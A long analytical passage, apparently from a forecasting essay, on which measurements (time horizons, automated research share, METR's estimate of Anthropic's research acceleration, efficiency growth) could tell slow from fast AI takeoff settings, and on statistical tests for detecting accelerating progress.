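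Uplift on human labour is 1/(1−f), so uplift minus 1 equals f/(1−f). In Kwa's model, this quantity therefore grows exponentially whenever effective compute does, as in the AI Futures Project's simple extrapolation. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At these rates, uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months across his range for v. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end, although his figure covers only coding and Kwa's covers all AI research.

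METR gives a median date of late 2032 for more than 99% automation of AI research, though elsewhere the same note gives mid-2032. In most runs, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's. Kwa cautiously assumed that AI never automates the last of the research tasks and that nothing makes up for a shortage of human work, and left the horizon trend out of the model. Kwa was less cautious in letting computing power replace labour slightly more easily than the AI Futures Model does.

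The model also doesn't represent research taste separately, so it can't distinguish a slow takeoff after full automation from a fast one. If superhuman taste makes research far more productive, takeoff could be faster than in any of Kwa's runs. He spent about 15 hours on the project and calls his parameter values educated guesses. He wanted to test the model on pre-2026 data, but AI had automated too little research before 2025, a problem that also affects Davidson's model.

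Differences in v show up fairly early in the model. Kwa puts the automated share in January 2026 between 25% and 50%. If two runs start at 50%, one with the fastest value of v and one with the slowest, and effective compute grows at a constant 13-fold a year, human labour uplift is twice as high in the fast run after about ten months. By then AI can do 82% of research tasks in the fast run and 63% in the slow run. If both start at 25%, uplift takes about 14 months to reach a twofold difference. Software progress differs much less at that point because labour has a small exponent, so a twofold lead in uplift makes research only 7% to 27% faster.

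### Where the settings separate

The table compares pairs of settings that differ mainly in one respect, except for the two researchers' full sets of medians. The entries for METR's model, a twofold gap in horizon, and taste alone are calculated with constant growth or fixed compute, as in the worked examples. The superintelligence dates are June 2028 plus the published takeoff lengths, assuming the taste parameter hardly affects the Automated Coder's arrival date.

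| Settings | When they separate | Automation of AI research at that point |
|---|---|---|
| METR's model, fastest and slowest automation | Twofold gap in labour uplift between late 2026 and early 2027 | 82% and 63% of research tasks, or 70% and 40% with the lower starting share |
| AI Futures Model, shrinking and constant horizon doublings, Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings | Twofold gap in horizon after about 17 months in the worked example; Automated Coder in 2029 or 2034 | Part of the coding |
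| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April 2026 medians | By June 2028, when only Kokotajlo's run has an Automated Coder; Lifland's has one in November 2029 | All coding in one run, part of it in the other |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's April 2026 settings with taste rates of 3.0 and 2.1 | After the Automated Coder in June 2028; superintelligence around June 2029 or March 2030 | All coding and a growing part of the choice of experiments |
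| Taste alone, doublings 30% shorter or 20% longer each time | Twofold gap in research uplift after 2.2 times the first doubling period, counted from full automation | 100% |

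## Which measurements separate the settings first

The first measurement to visibly diverge between two matched settings depends on which parameters differ between them. The table lists when each candidate measurement starts to differ between slow and fast settings in the models described so far.

| Measurement | When slow and fast settings predict different values |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Today, if the settings differ in the returns to efficiency research |
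| Time horizon | Before full automation of coding, if they differ in how hard each doubling is; hardly at all, if they differ only in research taste |
| Automated share of AI research | Before full automation of coding, if they differ in how fast automation spreads |
| Research uplift | Before full automation of coding, if they differ in how fast automation spreads; after it, if they differ in research taste |
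| Combined capability index | Slightly before full automation of coding, clearly after it |
| AI revenue | Around full automation of coding, or later if companies hold back their best models |
| Economic growth | Mostly after full automation of AI research, though earlier in Davidson's model, which has no delay in deployment |

### Time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the most closely watched series. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a 50%-success horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The doubling time is 196 days if the fit begins in 2019, 131 days if it begins in 2023 and 89 days if it begins in 2024. Over one year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 4, 7 and 17.

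In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo had already worried that METR would more or less give up on measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time people on. If that happened, nobody could tell whether horizons were heading for infinity or still growing exponentially.

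Measuring horizons long enough to tell the two curves apart would be expensive. In the earlier example of constant and shrinking doublings, the curves are a factor of two apart only after the horizon in the constant run has grown 19-fold. Starting from 16 hours, that means about 300 hours in the constant run and 600 in the other, or roughly two to four months of full-time work for a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that METR pays its human testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. At those rates, one attempt at a 300-hour task would cost between $22,500 and $75,000, and only 61% of attempts succeeded in one of METR's main task sets.

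In November, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), while warning that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This kind of judgement is close to research taste, which largely determines the speed of takeoff after coding is automated, but time horizons measured on checkable tasks leave most of it out.

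Equal proportional gains in the time horizon aren't equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, so part of the growth since then took place in the easier range. If horizons kept doubling at the same rate beyond 30 minutes, the underlying ability must have been improving faster, and a straight line on METR's chart could hide that acceleration.

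Kokotajlo also pointed to flaws in the method. As far as he knew, METR timed more skilled people on the longer tasks. And because of how METR fits its curve, a model can improve on some tasks yet receive a shorter time horizon.

Another measurement is the gap between test tasks and ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. He says the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, coding automation will arrive later than the AI Futures Project expects. But four months is a short period, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the measured horizon down.

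### The automated share

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurement of research automation. Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's model development into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, as Tadepalli describes. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to Anthropic, Claude "led" less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision.

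That increase is too fast for the count to be the automated share in the models. In METR's simple model, the ratio of automated to unautomated work doubles every 5 to 14 months. In Anthropic's count, the same ratio rose at least 35-fold in six months, or one doubling about every five weeks. The levels also differ, since Kwa put the automated share in January 2026 at 25% to 50%. One explanation is that a category counts as AI-led only when AI crosses a particular threshold, which could happen in many categories within a few months even if the underlying ability improved steadily.

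In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running finished models on coding work) had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. This measures how much OpenAI uses AI in research, not how much the company gains from it, which could be a great deal or very little.

A rising automated share can also leave the pace of progress almost unchanged, in slow and fast settings alike. Suppose that research labour counts for a third of the research input and experiment compute for two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's illustration. If AI labour is unlimited and the automated share rises from zero to 26%, research labour increases by 35% with σ = 0, and software progress speeds up by about 11%. With σ = 0.61, labour increases 2.2-fold and progress speeds up by about 29%. Either change could be too small to detect in a year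 of noisy benchmark scores. At an automated share of 80%, progress would be 1.7 times as fast with σ = 0 and 4 times as fast with σ = 0.61.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported a sharp rise in AI-led work but said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

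### Research uplift and the pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

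METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

These figures give a rough estimate of research uplift. If the old pace is 1 and the new one 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes capability progress about 1.6 times faster. Tadepalli cites an estimate that software supplied only about half of past growth in a capability index. If compute's contribution hasn't changed, software's has gone from 0.5 to 1.4. It would be 0.68 without AI, so AI roughly doubles the speed of software progress.

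Staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. A takeoff model that used 12 as its research uplift would predict a far earlier takeoff than the progress data support.

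With σ = 0 and labour counting for a third of the input, AI would need to do about 88% of research tasks to double the speed of software progress. With σ = 0.61, it would need to do about 56%. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still mainly assists with research and makes few fully autonomous contributions. So if METR's estimate is right, the slowest combination of settings looks doubtful. Either compute limits research less than Ho and Whitfill's weights imply, or AI speeds up many tasks that it can't yet do alone.

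The doubling is much weaker evidence about what happens after full automation, because the earlier runs with efficiency returns of 0.5 and 1.5 both speed up until AI can do more than half of the research tasks.

The estimate is also fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica reports. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds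 up research. He defends the redactions, saying the details would help competitors go faster, and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

Public data lag behind the data inside the company. With public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with the Mythos models, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) argues that this reading fails when unreleased models are included. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in its document for Haiku 5.5, and the newer unreleased models brought METR's estimate to about 1.9. In a fast takeoff this lag would matter more, because a model released after the same delay would be further behind the company's best.

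In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also checked how Anthropic had interpreted its data. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a company and an outside reviewer with access to its private data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, outsiders with less data could easily miss the crossing.

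### Combined capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost in a straight line since 2024. Epoch AI measured about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, and a September 2026 update gave 14 points a year since September 2024. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding, because Epoch AI tracks the best score of any public model, while METR followed one company and included its unreleased models.

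A company's progress can also speed up because it is catching up with the frontier. Suppose a developer starts 8 points behind and draws level a year later, while the frontier rises 14 points. The developer has gained 22 points, about 1.6 times the frontier's pace, with no acceleration in the field as a whole. This may partly explain why including other companies lowers METR's estimate to 1.4.

Epoch AI's history also shows that the slope can nearly double for reasons other than feedback from AI research. Growth after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before, nearly as large a jump as METR found at Anthropic. But the faster growth began almost a year before Anthropic launched its coding agent, when AI did little AI research. The scale-up of reinforcement learning, which Kokotajlo suspects is behind the faster horizon trend, could have raised the slope only once. A single change of slope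 is therefore weak evidence for a fast setting, because strong feedback would make the slope keep rising.

The index responds slowly because it is roughly proportional to the logarithm of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope equivalent to 15 points per tenfold increase. An extra doubling of software efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points, or a little under four months of progress at today's pace. In the simplest feedback model, slow and fast runs differed by only half a doubling after six months, or about 2 points.

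### Revenue and economic growth

AI revenue is easier to measure than AI capability. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would make him expect AGI sooner, and growth of twofold or less would make him expect it later. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. If both figures are right, revenue grew about 3.5-fold in nine months, a pace that would exceed fourfold over the full year.

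Revenue growth is evidence about the arrival date much more than the speed of takeoff. The AI Futures Project noted that revenue of $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. With threefold growth it would get there in 2033, and with twofold growth in 2038. We can't tell from any of these growth rates how long AI would take to go from automating coding to superintelligence. Revenue could also fall behind capability in a fast takeoff if a company used its compute for its own research or kept its best model to itself. In a slow takeoff, customers could find new uses for a model that isn't improving, so revenue could grow faster than capability.

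Economic growth is an even less direct measure. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI's measured contribution to GDP as small compared with its capabilities, and cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers are consistent with both a slow takeoff and the early part of a fast one, since firms take time to adopt new tools and much of the gain may never appear in output statistics.

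### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues combine several measurements to ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and fixed compute. For that to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, the increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch index, and the number of index points gained for each logarithmic unit of software efficiency.

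Suppose software becomes 1% more efficient. At 6.5 points per logarithmic unit, the index rises by 0.065 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, effective research effort rises by about 1%. With a return of 1, that extra effort makes software another 1% more efficient, so the loop just sustains itself, which is where the 15% threshold comes from.

Cunningham and colleagues get the return of 1 by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs, both of which they put at threefold a year. For the productivity gain per point, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point,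 compounded.

They conclude that the loops aren't yet strong enough, and consider even the 9% generous because self-reports tend to exaggerate. If the true uplift were twofold, the figure would be about 4.5% per point. Reaching 15% would have required about a ninefold uplift over the same 16 points. The twelvefold figure from October's polls would be enough if the newest internal model were only 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it is almost certainly further ahead. Research effort also doesn't rise in proportion to staff speed, because research needs compute for experiments too.

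The return of 1 is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues left out the recent surge in compute for running coding agents, because nobody has published that compute's share of research spending. If the share were 10% and the compute grew 100-fold in six months, research inputs would grow nearly sevenfold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency growth unchanged, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 27% per point.

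Some evidence suggests the loops are strengthening. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The research-decision results bear more directly on takeoff speed because choosing what to do next is part of research taste.

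Even a loop above the threshold might stop accelerating. AI helps most where people can check results easily, such as making models run faster, and less where they can't, such as designing new architectures. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to zero, the model becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". While it lasts, it can look exactly like the start of a fast takeoff.

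They also separate the narrow capabilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. An index made mostly of checkable tasks could accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities do. This makes the Epoch index, and Anthropic's version of it, weaker evidence of how fast AI will take over work in the rest of the economy.

### Algorithmic efficiency and the value of information

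Unlike the other measurements, algorithmic efficiency can already have different present values under slow and fast settings. With research staff growing at 0.86 logarithmic units a year, AI becomes 1.5 times more efficient each year in the earlier slow run, which has an efficiency return of 0.5, and 3.6 times more efficient in the fast run. An accurate measurement today would rule out at least one of these runs, but existing measurements aren't accurate enough.

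Tadepalli pools four of them. The most relevant one tracks the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, inferred from the prices of open models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.75. Both the slow and the fast run fall within that interval.

The other three estimates concern training. The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, and for image recognition it halved every 9 months. The last estimate counts just the improvements that work equally well at any scale, and is only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. It is an outlier, but it supports Chan and colleagues' warning that some past software progress may have depended on growing compute.

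Raw prices are a much less reliable measure. The price of reaching a fixed capability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those falls partly reflect cheaper chips and changes in what companies charge. Developers also use extra training compute to make models cheaper to run, so a company with a growing training budget can cut prices without better algorithms.

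The choice of efficiency estimate can change whether acceleration is predicted to be self-sustaining. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' condition to the estimates they list, assuming in each case that research inputs grow threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Productivity gain per index point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
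| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Main training run, the value they use | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development, February 2026 estimate | 7% |

The estimated actual gain, 9%, is too small in every row except the last. Assuming tenfold growth in efficiency, the same uplift data would imply that AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration.

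Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He calculates each input's value of information, which is how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear, on average, if we learned that input exactly and the others stayed uncertain.

| Input | Share of the uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research inputs | 11% |
| Thickness of the tail of long tasks | 2% |
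| Substitution elasticity | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth rate of the time horizon | 0% (rounded) |

Uncertainty here means the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether an explosion happens. The chance of one is 49%, so the outcome is close to a coin toss. Learning the efficiency rate would remove 45% of the variance, leaving us, on average, about as unsure as we would be about an event with an 84% chance. An explosion happens in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning all five other inputs together, but not efficiency, would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency combines with the other inputs, so removing it would require learning all six.

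The growth of the time horizon, the most watched series, does almost nothing to separate the settings because its measured range hardly changes the answer. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. With the other inputs at their baseline, the capability return falls from 4.2 to 2.8 across that interval, and an explosion needs only a value above 1. The doubling time would have to reach about 450 days to prevent one. Efficiency matters more because its return is 1.07, so a rate about 7% lower would reverse the result. The four estimates of that rate differ by a factor of 13.

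The ranking depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. His range for the horizon covers statistical error in the past doubling time. It leaves out Fithian's finding that equal steps aren't equally hard, and the possibility that the trend bends or that METR's tasks poorly represent research. The trend also matters more if long tasks make up more of research than he assumes. With the lower tail estimate of 0.52, the capability condition fails once doublings take longer than about 180 days, and the average since 2019 was 196 days.

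His definition of efficiency also includes gains in quality. The price series would miss these however precise it became, because it tracks only the cost of reaching a fixed score. He draws the inputs independently, which leaves out any link between efficiency and horizons, such as a new training method that raises both.

The ranking also applies only to whether progress would eventually explode with fixed compute and staff. The order could be very different for predicting when AI will automate coding. In the AI Futures Model, that date depends most on the shape of the horizon trend, and efficiency growth matters mainly through its effect on effective compute. A government that wants to know how soon to prepare has good reason to follow the horizon trend. To learn how fast events will move after coding is automated, it would need efficiency data held mostly by AI companies, starting with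 the compute used to train models since 2024.

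## How much data it takes to tell the settings apart

Suppose AI has taken over all the research at an AI company, and the company later publishes one estimate of how much its software has improved since then. Whether that estimate can distinguish the slow setting from the fast one depends on the gap between the two runs and the size of the error. In the simplest feedback model, the gap was about 0.1 doublings of software quality after three months, 0.5 after six and 2.6 after twelve. If we assume errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a doubling, about two thirds of estimates fall within half a doubling of the truth, and 95% within one doubling.

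The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an estimate favours one setting. It is the probability of getting that estimate under one setting divided by the probability of getting it under the other. If the fast run is the real one and the estimate lands exactly on it, the ratio is

exp(gap² / (2 × error²))

This is also the median ratio, since half of all estimates land above the true value and half below.

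| Months since full automation | Gap in doublings | Typical likelihood ratio | Probability of the fast run, starting from 50% | Chance that the estimate favours the wrong run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 50.5% | 46% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 31% |
| 12 | 2.6 | Several hundred thousand | Over 99.999% | 0.5% |

A ratio of 1.6 means the estimate is 1.6 times as probable if the fast run is real as if the slow run is real. We update a forecast by multiplying its odds by the ratio. Someone who thinks the two runs are equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1 and ends with 1.6 to 1, or a 62% chance of the fast run. Someone who gives the fast run only a 10% chance ends at about 15%. After three months, neither has any reason to change their mind.

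The ratio is very sensitive to the error because the formula squares it. Cutting the error from half a doubling to a quarter raises the six-month ratio from 1.6 to about 7. Raising it to a full doubling lowers the twelve-month ratio to about 30. The efficiency series that Tadepalli considers most relevant has an error of about two thirds of a doubling over a year, which would give a twelve-month ratio of about 2,000.

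A single estimate typically gives a likelihood ratio of 20, enough to move a 50% forecast to about 95%, after about nine months. Monthly estimates with independent errors reach that ratio after about eight months, only slightly sooner. The early estimates add almost nothing because the gap between the settings' predictions grows with the square of time, and the evidence, measured by the logarithm of the ratio, grows with the square of the gap. Over the early months, an estimate made twice as late therefore gives roughly sixteen times as much evidence.

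The ratios in the hundreds of thousands also depend on large errors almost never happening. Suppose that one estimate in a hundred is wrong, through a bug or a contaminated benchmark, and could land anywhere within a range of five doublings. The ratio could then never go much above 400. A ratio of 400 would still convince most people, but someone who initially gave the fast run a one-in-a-thousand chance would raise that to only about 29%.

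### Steady or accelerating arrivals

In this example, progress follows a smooth curve and only the measurement is uncertain. Real research produces separate improvements at irregular times, so software could improve quickly for a few months by luck. Li and colleagues add this randomness to the feedback equation. In their model, each improvement multiplies software quality by 1 + h, so h = 0.01 is a 1% gain and h = 1 is a doubling. Improvements arrive at random times, at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where A is software quality and ε is the feedback exponent from the simplest model. In this model, randomness changes the date of a blow-up but not whether it happens, which still depends on whether r is above 1.

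They then ask how many improvements an observer must see to tell steady progress from accelerating progress. Under steady progress, r is 1 and improvements keep arriving at the same average rate. Under accelerating progress, every improvement makes the next one arrive a little sooner. The amount is

ℓ = ε ln(1 + h)

which is the increase in the natural logarithm of the arrival rate per improvement. In the fast setting, with ε = 0.39, a 1% improvement gives ℓ = 0.0039, so the arrival rate rises by about 0.4%. An improvement that doubles software quality gives ℓ = 0.27, and the arrival rate rises by 31%.

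The observer watches a fixed number of improvements, n, and then makes one decision. Li and colleagues require the chance of a wrong decision to be at most 5%, whichever kind of progress is real. For small ℓ, the number of improvements needed is about

n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

The reasoning is similar to the single-estimate example. One waiting time gives very little information, because random waits of this kind vary by as much as their average. After k improvements, the two hypotheses differ by kℓ in the logarithm of the arrival rate, so the next wait adds about (kℓ)²/2 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This is the earlier formula with an error of 1. The first n waits together add about ℓ²n³/6. The observer can decide once this total reaches a fixed size, so the number of waits needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3).

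For a 5% error rate, the total must be about 5.4, which corresponds to a typical likelihood ratio of about 220. This is stricter than the ratio of 20 in the earlier example because it also allows for unlucky draws. With one estimate and an error of half a doubling, it would take about ten months to tell the slow and fast runs apart by this standard.

Li and colleagues calculate exact numbers for four sizes of improvement. In every case, software quality initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, and the arrival rate then follows the fast setting. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much faster progress has become by the time of the decision.

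| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time of the decision | Average time left before the blow-up (90% range) | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) | 3 times |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.9 to 2.8) | 11 times |
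| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months (0.1 to 0.6) | 89 times |

These numbers come from an October 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues, who offer them as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts. The detection law is the main new result. Many of the formulas for the blow-up date were already known from work on other random processes, including traffic control on computer networks.

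### Why lumpy progress shortens the warning

If each improvement makes software 1% better, one arrives about every two days at the start. The observer needs 130 of them to tell the settings apart reliably. By then software is about 3.6 times as good as it was, and most of the expected time before the blow-up remains. If each improvement is a doubling, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and the observer needs nine doublings. By then software is 512 times as good, and most of the takeoff has already happened.

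This follows from the detection law. If ℓ is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many improvements, since 8^(2/3) = 4. But each improvement is only about an eighth as large, so together they add up to about half as much progress. With smaller improvements, the observer can average out the random variation in waiting times before software has advanced very far.

The calculation compares the fast run with steady growth, which lies between the fast and slow runs of the earlier example. The fast and slow runs are easier to tell apart, because their arrival rates diverge about 1.7 times as quickly. By the same law, about 90 improvements of 1% would be enough, which would take about five months in the fast run and seven in the slow one. These figures are a best case because they assume the observer sees every improvement as it arrives.

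A weaker acceleration takes longer to detect but leaves more time afterward. With r = 1.1 instead of 1.386, and 1% improvements, the law gives about 320 improvements needed for detection. They take about a year and a half to arrive, and the blow-up is then still almost four years away. The warning can therefore be short because progress comes in big steps or because feedback is strong, and a long wait for detection doesn't by itself mean that little time is left.

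### How uncertain the date remains

Randomness turns the simplest model's single blow-up date, 16.65 months, into a range of dates. The next table gives the distribution that Li and colleagues calculate with the same fast setting, using the same r and initial pace in all four rows.

| Gain from each improvement | Average time to the blow-up | 90% range | Chance of a blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
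| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

When improvements are doublings, two runs with identical settings can reach the blow-up almost two years apart. Much of that spread comes from the waits for the first few improvements, since later waits are too short to matter much. A fast run that happens to start with a long wait will look slow for months, and an observer could easily mistake chance for weak feedback. For the same average blow-up date, the spread would be wider if improvements varied in size.

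As the blow-up approaches, the forecast's absolute error shrinks but its relative error does not, even for an observer who knows every parameter exactly. This is because, after each improvement, the rest of the process is a sped-up copy of the whole. If each improvement is a doubling, the average time left after it is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 90% range is always 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 9.7 to 31.9 months when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, and about one to three and a half months when it is two weeks. Between improvements, the forecast date drifts later the longer the next one takes, and it jumps earlier when that improvement arrives.

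Real observers don't know the parameters. If r may be anywhere around 1, including just above it, the average wait for a blow-up is infinite, even in a model where a blow-up is certain whenever r is above 1. This is because halving ε doubles the wait in the smooth version of the model, so values of ε very close to zero give enormous waits.

For the range of r that Li and colleagues use, the chance of waiting longer than t months approaches 8.67/t, which is about 0.7% for a hundred years. Waits between ten and a hundred years add about 20 months to the average, and each further tenfold range adds about 20 more, so the average is infinite. A forecast of this kind should therefore give a median and the probabilities of particular dates instead of an average. The average is infinite only because r is uncertain. If r is known and above 1, the random waits have a finite average.

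More data can reduce the uncertainty about r, but not the uncertainty from future luck. No number of improvements is enough to detect every possible acceleration, because for any fixed n, some value of ℓ is so small that the accelerating record looks almost exactly like a steady one. The observer therefore has to decide beforehand on the weakest acceleration worth detecting. Ord similarly argues that, for feedback loops in general, tiny differences near the borderline between kinds of growth lead to very different futures, while our measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

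### What the test leaves out

Li and colleagues made their experiment as favourable to the observer as they could. Most of their simplifications make detection look quicker than it would be in practice.

The observer knows the arrival rate at the start. Without it, a run of quick arrivals could mean that progress is accelerating or was always a bit faster than people thought. The observer could then separate the hypotheses only by how the waiting times change over the record. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that this would take about 1.59 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. With 1% improvements, the observer would need about 207 instead of 130. The decision would come after about nine months instead of 6.6, with seven and a half months left instead of ten. With doublings, the observer would need 14 or 15, and less than half a month would remain, although the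 factor is less reliable for large improvements. METR's comparison at Anthropic has the same problem, because the company's earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

The observer also knows when the acceleration would have begun, but in practice the starting point is unclear, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even defining an intelligence explosion precisely is difficult. An observer who has to consider many possible starting dates is more likely to find an apparent acceleration by chance, and so needs stronger evidence. A long, steady record from before the acceleration would help by showing the baseline rate. *Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes* (2021) studies a related statistical problem, detecting sudden and perhaps temporary changes in the rate of random events, whereas feedback from AI research would probably raise the rate gradually.

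The test allows only one decision, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. A government or a company would look at the data repeatedly. If it made twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Checks on overlapping data aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Checking often therefore requires a stricter threshold, which delays the alarm. But it also allows a decision as soon as the evidence is overwhelming, which in some runs would come before the full count. The single-decision test could therefore overstate or understate the data needed. Li and colleagues leave the best design for repeated checks as an open problem.

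The most unrealistic assumption may be that the observer sees every improvement as soon as it occurs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later, the maintainers withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Someone counting new ideas could have counted 722, 719 or 372, and many of the results still lacked a computer-checked proof. Improvements to AI software are even harder to count because companies keep most of them secret.

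If an observer sees a random one in eight of the improvements, only about twice as many must happen before the observer can tell the settings apart. With 1% improvements, that would take about ten and a half months, with about six months left. The problem would be much worse if the visible share changed over time. A company that published less as its research sped up could make progress seem to slow down in the public record.

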